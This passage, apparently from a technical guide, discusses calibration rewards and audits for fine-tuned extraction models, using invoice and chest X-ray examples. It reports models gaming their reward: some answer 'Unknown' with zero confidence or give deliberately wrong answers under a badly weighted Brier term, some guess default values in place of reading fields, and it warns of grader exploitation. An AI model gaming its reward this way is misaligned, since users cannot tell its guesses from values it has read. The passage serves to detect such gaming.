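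The model still gives default values, but it should now mark them as uncertain. A model that ignores the invoices would score highest by answering USD with 85% confidence, "invoice" with 90%, and so on. The guessing floor becomes (0.85² + 0.90² + 0.95² + 0.60² + 0) / 5 = 0.56, compared with 0.66 under plain field-average credit.

Confidence scoring also increases the incentive to read a field with a strong default. Reading the currency perfectly earns 0.15 more than guessing it under plain credit, and 1 − 0.85² ≈ 0.28 more under RLCR's reward. But a model can report accurate confidence without reading the field, since 85% on every invoice is accurate across the collection. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model to forecast events, distinguishes between points a forecaster loses by failing to find evidence and points it loses by misjudging the evidence it has found.

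#### How confidence relates to the answer threshold

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, show that rewards of this kind are equivalent to averaging over many answer thresholds. For RLCR, suppose we pick a threshold t uniformly at random between 0 and 1 after the model states its confidence. If the confidence is above t, the answer earns 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If the confidence is below t, the field stays blank and earns t. Doubling the average score over all t and subtracting 1 gives exactly RLCR's reward.

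One training run therefore prepares the model for every threshold. In the earlier example, a model was right about the currency on 99%, 80% or 60% of invoices, depending on the scan, and each of the four penalties required a different policy. A single model that output those three probabilities could reproduce all four policies.

In practice, a single model may do worse than one trained for a particular threshold, as Mohamadi and colleagues found on MATH at a penalty of 10.

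#### Results from question answering

Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of the necessary paragraphs from the prompt, so the task resembles extraction from documents that may lack a field. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
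|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. RLCR made stated confidence accurate on average with almost no loss in answer accuracy, but an AUROC of 0.69 means that many wrong answers still had higher confidence than right ones. A user who sets a high confidence threshold will therefore lose many right values.

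On six other datasets, the calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model trained only on correctness. An extraction model's confidence figures may similarly be less accurate for new suppliers or new kinds of document.

A simpler method is to average the probabilities that the correctness-trained model assigned to the words of its answer. On HotpotQA this ranked answers about as well, with an AUROC of 0.72. Its calibration error was 0.36, but a developer could correct that by measuring how often answers at each probability level are right. On math it was almost useless, with an AUROC of 0.52. Extraction seems closer to HotpotQA than to math, so the method is worth trying before a special training run.

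#### Rewards that favor wrong answers

The confidence term must not outweigh the credit for being right. If the reward is the Brier term alone, the safest output is an answer that is certain to be wrong, with a confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model this way, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero on every dataset.

Giving the Brier term twice the weight of correctness causes a milder version of the problem. The expected reward for an honest answer becomes 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below 50%. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0, so the model should give up on every question it is more likely to get wrong. Accuracy on the version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs fell most, in relative terms, on the hardest questions:

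| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier term with weight 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Brier term with weight 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

Some models learned to answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Weighting the Brier penalty twice as heavily as correctness reduced accuracy to almost nothing on one math dataset but had hardly any effect on another. Tan and colleagues prove that any weight up to 1 is safe. A grader that gives half a point for correctness and subtracts the full Brier score has an effective weight of 2, so a developer should check the ratio of the two terms.

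*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) instead optimizes confidence separately from the answer, so the confidence reward has no direct influence on which answer the model gives.

Tan and colleagues leave partial credit to future work, and lenient matching causes problems here. If a field gets a similarity score s instead of 0 or 1, the best confidence to report is the expected similarity, so a near miss on an invoice total could have a confidence of 90% even though the amount is certainly wrong. The best expected reward becomes the mean of s minus the variance of s, which favors safe half-matches. A value that always scores 0.5 has an expected reward of 0.5, while a value that is exactly right 60% of the time and otherwise scores 0 has an expected reward of only 0.36. Fields with a confidence therefore need strict matching, as penalized fields do.

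#### Normalization and overconfidence

Dividing by the group's standard deviation distorts confidence, much as it distorts penalties. Take the earlier 100 invoices that don't show their currency, 85 in dollars and 15 in euros, with currency as the only field. For each invoice, one sample answers USD with 80% confidence and another with 90%.

| Invoice | Reward at 80% | Reward at 90% | Difference |
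|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars (85 invoices) | 0.96 | 0.99 | +0.03 |
| Euros (15 invoices) | −0.64 | −0.81 | −0.17 |

Without the division, the two differences balance (85 × 0.03 = 15 × 0.17), as they should when the true probability is halfway between 80% and 90%. With the division, the better sample in each pair gets +1 and the other −1, however small the difference. The higher confidence gets +1 on 85 invoices and −1 on 15, so training keeps raising confidence toward 100% and the model presents its default values as certain.

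*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found this overconfidence in experiments with standard GRPO, but found well-calibrated predictions without the division. Ye and colleagues extend the analysis to questions with more than two outcomes, where the probabilities can also become too flat or shift from one outcome to another. In their forecasting experiments, the division made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the most probable outcome was right, so an accuracy score would not reveal the problem.

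As with penalties, the distortion should be smaller in records with many fields. If a hosted service's formula is unknown, a developer can do a short run and then compare the model's stated confidence with its actual accuracy.

#### Practical costs

Confidence scoring avoids the problem of an option never appearing in the samples, because every output states a confidence, though the stated confidences do need to differ between samples. Damani and colleagues tried a short round of supervised fine-tuning on 500 math examples before RLCR. This reduced calibration error on math from 0.10 to 0.08, but accuracy on other tasks was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the fine-tuning.

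The outputs also become longer. On HotpotQA the RLCR model wrote 249 tokens per question, including an analysis of its own uncertainty, while the model trained only on correctness wrote 92. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, it wrote 113 tokens and its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09. For a record with dozens of fields, stating confidences without an analysis is probably the better compromise.

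## Checking a tuned model for default values

Two models can earn the same average reward on the invoices even though one reads the fields and the other fills in defaults. The figures below are invented, for a test set of 1,000 documents with the usual base rates. For simplicity, every document that isn't in dollars is in euros, and every one that isn't an invoice is a credit note.

| Field | Guessing floor | Guessing model | Reading model |
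|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | 85% | 85% | 88% |
| Document type | 90% | 90% | 84% |
| Tax-exempt | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Purchase-order number | 60% | 60% | 72% |
| Total amount | 0% | 70% | 66% |
| Average | 66% | 80% | 80% |

The guessing model reads the total and gives the default value for every other field, while the reading model tries to read every field and makes some mistakes in each. The checks below start with those a developer can run during training and end with those that need specially edited documents.

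### During training

The easiest check is to plot each field's score against its guessing floor, the score the model would get from default values alone. For a multigrader, OpenAI's dashboard shows the training and validation rewards of each grader below the overall reward. To see the five invoice fields separately, a developer needs five graders joined by a formula, because a single Python grader that averages the fields produces only one curve.

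The validation curve is the one to compare with the floor, because the training reward at each step depends on which documents were in the batch. OpenAI warns against comparing training rewards between steps for this reason. In its sample log, the training reward is 0.42 and the validation reward is 0.68 at the same step. The size of a reported gain can also depend on which step is chosen. Godoy's mean reward started at 0.488, peaked at 0.661 at step 190 and settled at about 0.58 to 0.59, a rise of 35% to the peak but about 20% to the final level.

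Some training software filters the groups before it logs the reward, which makes the training curve even less useful. In *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking*, Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fill in a checklist of 12 findings from a chest X-ray. Their software replaced every group whose samples all earned the same reward. The logged average stayed between 0.50 and 0.54 throughout training, although the model was learning.

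If a field's score rises to its floor and stays there, the model has probably settled on the default value. For the purchase-order number, this would happen at 0.60. A score below the floor doesn't show that a model is guessing. The reading model scores six points below the floor on document type, much as Finley's tornado forecasts scored lower than always predicting "no tornado" would have.

The second curve to plot is the share of outputs equal to the default. OpenAI saves the prompts, samples and grader outputs from each validation step, so a developer can count the defaults there. The guessing model gives the default 100% of the time in four fields. The reading model answers USD on 80% of documents, "invoice" on 79%, "false" on 87% and "not stated" on 58%, all slightly below the base rates. If the share passes the base rate and keeps rising, the model is dropping the rarer values.

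The third is the share of groups in which every sample agrees. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* logs the share of samples whose group has no variation in reward. verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, written for diffusion models such as image generators, treats a persistently high share, for example above 0.5, as a sign that rewards have saturated or tasks are too easy or too hard. It also recommends watching the average spread within groups, which typically declines first.

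Both measures use the total reward, so they can look normal when the model has stopped learning one field. The standard deviation of that field's score across the whole batch doesn't reveal the problem either. If the model always answers "not stated", its score for the field is 1 on 60% of documents and 0 on the rest. The standard deviation is then 0.49, even though the score doesn't vary within any group.

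It is better to count how often the model gives the default value for each field, using only documents where the default is wrong, because giving the default is harmless when it is correct. Vosoughi and colleagues published a similar count. In one run, only 4% of the 334 groups scored on pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) contained both right and wrong results, compared with 45% for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). After training, the models marked effusion much more often but still almost never marked a pneumothorax.

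### Which checkpoints to keep

OpenAI saves a checkpoint at every validation step but keeps only the three with the highest average validation reward, which can favor checkpoints that guess default values. In the earlier example, switching to defaults for three fields raised the average reward from 0.79 to 0.81. If a model makes that switch halfway through training, the later checkpoints score higher than the earlier ones, and all three that OpenAI keeps may be ones that guess.

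OpenAI warns that a model can earn a high reward by exploiting the grader, and advises developers to inspect the model before deployment. By then, an earlier checkpoint that read more fields instead of guessing their defaults may no longer exist. A developer who sees the model returning a field's default value more often during training can pause the job, which creates a checkpoint at that step, and test that checkpoint before continuing.

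Adding more documents with rare values to the validation set lowers the scores of checkpoints that guess default values, so the developer is less likely to select them. The reward on this set no longer estimates the reward in normal use, so the developer also needs a test set in which values occur at their original rates.

### Before release

After training, a developer can run several checks on one set of saved outputs. The quickest is to compare how often the model gives each value with how often that value is correct. The guessing model never answers EUR, although 150 of the 1,000 documents are in euros. The model that Zhou and colleagues trained on hospital records without balancing the classes would also have failed this check, because it predicted the more common label too often.

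This check also works on new documents without reference records, as long as the base rates haven't changed. But a model can easily pass it without reading the documents. One that answers USD at random 85% of the time and EUR the other 15% matches the true frequencies.

Accuracy on the documents where the default is wrong is more informative. The guessing model gets none of these right in any of the four fields. The table shows the reading model's results, along with two measures that cover all the documents.

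| Field | Documents where the default is wrong | Reading model's accuracy on them | Balanced accuracy | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | 150 | 77% | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Document type | 100 | 75% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Tax-exempt | 50 | 80% | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Purchase-order number | 400 | 60% | 0.70 | 0.57 |

Samples of rare values can be small, so extra examples are worth collecting for this test. With only 50 tax-exempt documents, the 95% confidence interval for the reading model's 80% score runs from about 67% to 89%. A model can also pass by learning that a certain German supplier bills in euros, so the best test documents come from suppliers that have used more than one currency.

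#### Balanced accuracy and kappa

A model could do well on rare values by outputting them too often, so the developer also needs a measure that counts the resulting errors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each true value. The reading model gets 90% of the dollar documents and 77% of the euro documents right, so its balanced accuracy is 0.83. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0.50 when there are two possible values. Purchase-order numbers have no fixed list of values, so for them the table shows the average of the accuracy on documents with a number and the accuracy on documents without one.

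Cohen's kappa compares accuracy with the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is each value's share of the outputs times its share of the references, summed over all values. For the reading model's currencies this is 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.71, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.71) / 0.29 = 0.59. A model that always gives the same answer has a kappa of 0.

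The reading model has its highest balanced accuracy on the tax-exempt field, where it finds 40 of the 50 exempt documents. But it also marks 90 taxable documents as exempt, so fewer than a third of its "true" answers are right, and its kappa is only 0.40. If false exemptions are expensive, kappa is the more useful measure.

Kappa is hard to compare between fields or datasets because it depends on how common each value is. *Human level information extraction from clinical reports with finetuned language models* reports that human annotators agreed on 93.3% of fields in prostate reports and 92.4% in reports on MDS, a group of blood disorders. Their average kappa was 0.88 for the prostate reports but 0.54 for the MDS reports, probably because one value dominates more of the MDS fields. A model's kappa is therefore easier to interpret next to the kappa of two people labeling the same field.

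#### Data with different base rates

Suppose half the documents in a new test set have a non-default value in each of the first four fields, and each model's accuracy on default values and on non-default values stays the same. The reading model's average falls only from 0.80 to 0.77, while the guessing model's falls to 0.54. If this mix were used for validation during training, the reading model would rank well ahead.

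Reweighting the old test documents can produce these figures, but it adds no information beyond the accuracies already measured. Documents from a different source, such as a subsidiary that bills mostly in euros, are a better test. Unfamiliar layouts could also lower the score there. They are the more likely cause if accuracy falls on both dollar and euro documents. If it falls only on the euro documents, the model is probably relying on the old base rate.

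#### Sorting the errors

Contextual AI's *ExtractBench* distinguishes omissions and hallucinations from accuracy errors, where a field has a value but the model gives the wrong one. It counts structural errors, such as invalid JSON, separately.

Default values can cause all three kinds of content error:

- Answering "not stated" when the invoice has a purchase-order number is an omission.
- Answering USD on a euro invoice is an accuracy error.
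- Answering USD on a document without a currency is a hallucination.

For the purchase-order number, suppose the reading model's 280 errors are 100 omissions, 120 hallucinations and 60 accuracy errors. The guessing model makes 400 omissions and no other errors, so it would get a perfect score on a test that counts only hallucinations. The published error counts for ReceiptBench have a similar limit. Wang and colleagues found 849 missing values and 248 hallucinations for their tuned 4-billion-parameter model, which could reflect either caution or leaving fields blank by default.

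Accuracy errors need a closer look, because a wrong value may still come from the page. In an example from the other *ExtractBench*, by Zhang and colleagues, Gemma4 26B made reading errors on an oil-field form, copying four numbers correctly but putting each one a line too low. A wrong value that equals the default and appears nowhere on the page is much more likely to be a guess.

Checking whether a value appears on the page is therefore an easy extra test. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) applied a check of this kind to values that Claude Sonnet 5 extracted from the text of receipts in CORD, a public dataset. Only 49% of the values were right overall, but those with support on the page were right 35 percentage points more often than those without it. The test doesn't work when the extracted value is "not stated", and it can wrongly flag USD when the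 page has only a dollar sign and a New York address.

### Removing or changing the document

A developer can send the model a blank page to see which value it falls back on. The result means little unless the schema allows "not stated" or an abstention, because the PhantomFill experiments found that models often invent values when the format leaves them no alternative. A blank page is also unlike most training documents, so a model that answers "not stated" may still guess on a faint scan, and one that fills in USD as the currency may still read clear invoices well.

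Shuffling the saved outputs avoids these problems. The developer compares each output with the reference record of a different document, chosen at random, and measures how far accuracy falls. For currency, the reading model's accuracy falls from 88% to about 71%, the chance agreement used in kappa, while the guessing model's accuracy stays at 85%.

Vosoughi and colleagues used this test on their X-ray checklists, shuffling them 200 times among images tested on the same finding. They measured discrimination with the Youden index. When there are two possible answers, this is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so a model that ignores the image scores 0. Before training, the checklists scored 2.9%, which was within the range of the shuffled results. The three trained models scored 13.9%, 12.2% and 7.6%, above their highest shuffled scores of 8.8%, 8.0% and 6.7% respectively, so their checklists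 contained information about the particular images.

For invoices, a stricter version of the test shuffles documents only within the same supplier. If accuracy still falls, the model used more than the supplier's identity. If accuracy doesn't fall and the supplier always uses the same value, the result is inconclusive.

#### Changing one value

The most direct test is to change one value and see whether the output changes to match. A developer could take legible dollar invoices, change the currency and related details to euros, and count how often the answer changes to EUR. For the purchase-order number, the developer could add one to an invoice that lacks it and delete one from an invoice that has it. Changing an unrelated detail, such as the invoice date, is a useful control because the currency should stay the same.

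*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows that accuracy on ordinary images can hide a model's reliance on default values. The experiment used 197 pairs of images, each with a normal picture and an edited one in which a familiar count had changed, such as an animal's number of legs. A small Qwen model answered correctly on 138 of the normal images but on only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 pairs, it gave the same answer after the edit. Rewording the question made little difference.

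Those edits contradict common knowledge, so they are probably harder than a change from dollars to euros. Real documents can also form pairs. Vosoughi and colleagues matched X-rays whose labels agreed on 11 findings and differed on the twelfth. Two invoices from the same supplier that differ only in whether they have a purchase-order number would serve the same purpose without editing.

#### Defaults on illegible pages

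A model that gives default values only on illegible pages can pass nearly all these tests. Suppose it reads the currency perfectly on 900 clear documents and answers USD on 100 illegible ones, and that 85% of each group are in dollars. Its accuracy is 98.5% overall and 90% on euro documents, and its kappa is 0.94. If the edited invoices are all clear, its answer also matches every edit.

Reporting results separately for legible and illegible documents would reveal default-value guessing. The guessing may not be a fault, since USD is right on 85 of the 100 illegible documents and no other answer would earn more under field-average credit. But users can't tell these guesses from values the model has read. More training on the same reward wouldn't fix that, but letting the model abstain or state its confidence would.

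It matters if the model falls back on the default value too early. A developer can test this by blurring copies of clear euro invoices in steps and asking a person to read the same copies. If the model switches to USD while the person can still read "EUR", it is using the default on pages it should be able to read.

### A published audit of chest X-ray checklists

Vosoughi and colleagues audited a tuned model finding by finding. The model lists which of the 12 findings are present or absent and may leave some out. A second model, the checker, reads the checklist and one sentence from the patient's report, but doesn't see the image, and decides whether the checklist supports the sentence. The reward is 1 if the decision matches a label taken automatically from the report, and 0 otherwise. Similar problems can arise with this reward, although it isn't field-average credit.

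On X-rays from new patients, discrimination rose by 12.6 points according to a simple rule that compares the checklist with the label, and by 11.8 points according to an independent medical checker. The results for individual findings, from the validation images, were much less even:

- The share of pleural effusions that the model marked rose from 7% to 67%, but it also marked effusion on 47% of images without one, up from 1%.
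- False reports of consolidation (solid-looking areas of lung) fell from 82% to 39%, and those of edema (fluid in the lungs) from 70% to 48%.
- In two of the three training runs, the model marked an enlarged heart on every image.
- It almost never marked pneumothorax or fractures, either before or after training.

An answer of "enlarged heart" on every image is a fixed value that the average gain conceals.

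The clearest case of default values came from supervised fine-tuning. A model trained on complete checklists marked nothing as present on 432 of 476 images. Most findings were absent from each image in the training labels, but only 17.7% of images had no findings. Choosing the most common value for each finding therefore produced a combination that was usually wrong, as in the invoice with the impossible country and currency. A version that gave present findings about six times the weight improved discrimination by 15.1 points, compared with 9.7 for reinforcement learning, though each figure comes from a single run.

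#### How unmentioned findings changed the gain

During training, the software entered every unmentioned finding as absent before the checker read the list. The three trained models listed an average of 7.6, 10.7 and 11.9 of the 12 findings. Vosoughi and colleagues then scored the same saved checklists twice, once as the model wrote them and once in the training format, which also puts the findings in a fixed order. The table shows the gain in discrimination from training, in percentage points.

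| Checker and patients | As written | Training format |
|---|---|---|
| Checker used in training, validation | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Independent checker, validation | 7.0 | 3.1 |
| Checker used in training, new patients | 6.4 | 11.2 |
| Independent checker, new patients | 12.5 | 9.6 |

The format raised the gain for one checker and lowered it for the other, although what the model had learned did not change. On the validation images, neither change was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was, at 6.2 points (95% interval 2.0 to 10.5). Most of that difference came from the added absences rather than the fixed order.

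The checkers disagreed about how to treat findings the checklist didn't mention. When an unlisted finding was labeled absent, the share of correct negative sentences that a checker accepted ranged from 1% to 97% across eight models. Telling the checkers that unlisted findings were absent didn't remove the difference between the two checkers in the table. Penalizing omissions during training produced complete checklists but no detectable improvement in discrimination.

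An extraction grader can count a missing key as wrong or treat it as "not stated". Suppose a starting model leaves out the purchase-order key whenever it finds no number, and tuning teaches it to write "not stated" instead. Scores will rise a lot under the first rule and stay the same under the second. Scoring the saved outputs from before and after tuning under both rules shows how much of the gain comes from this change in format.
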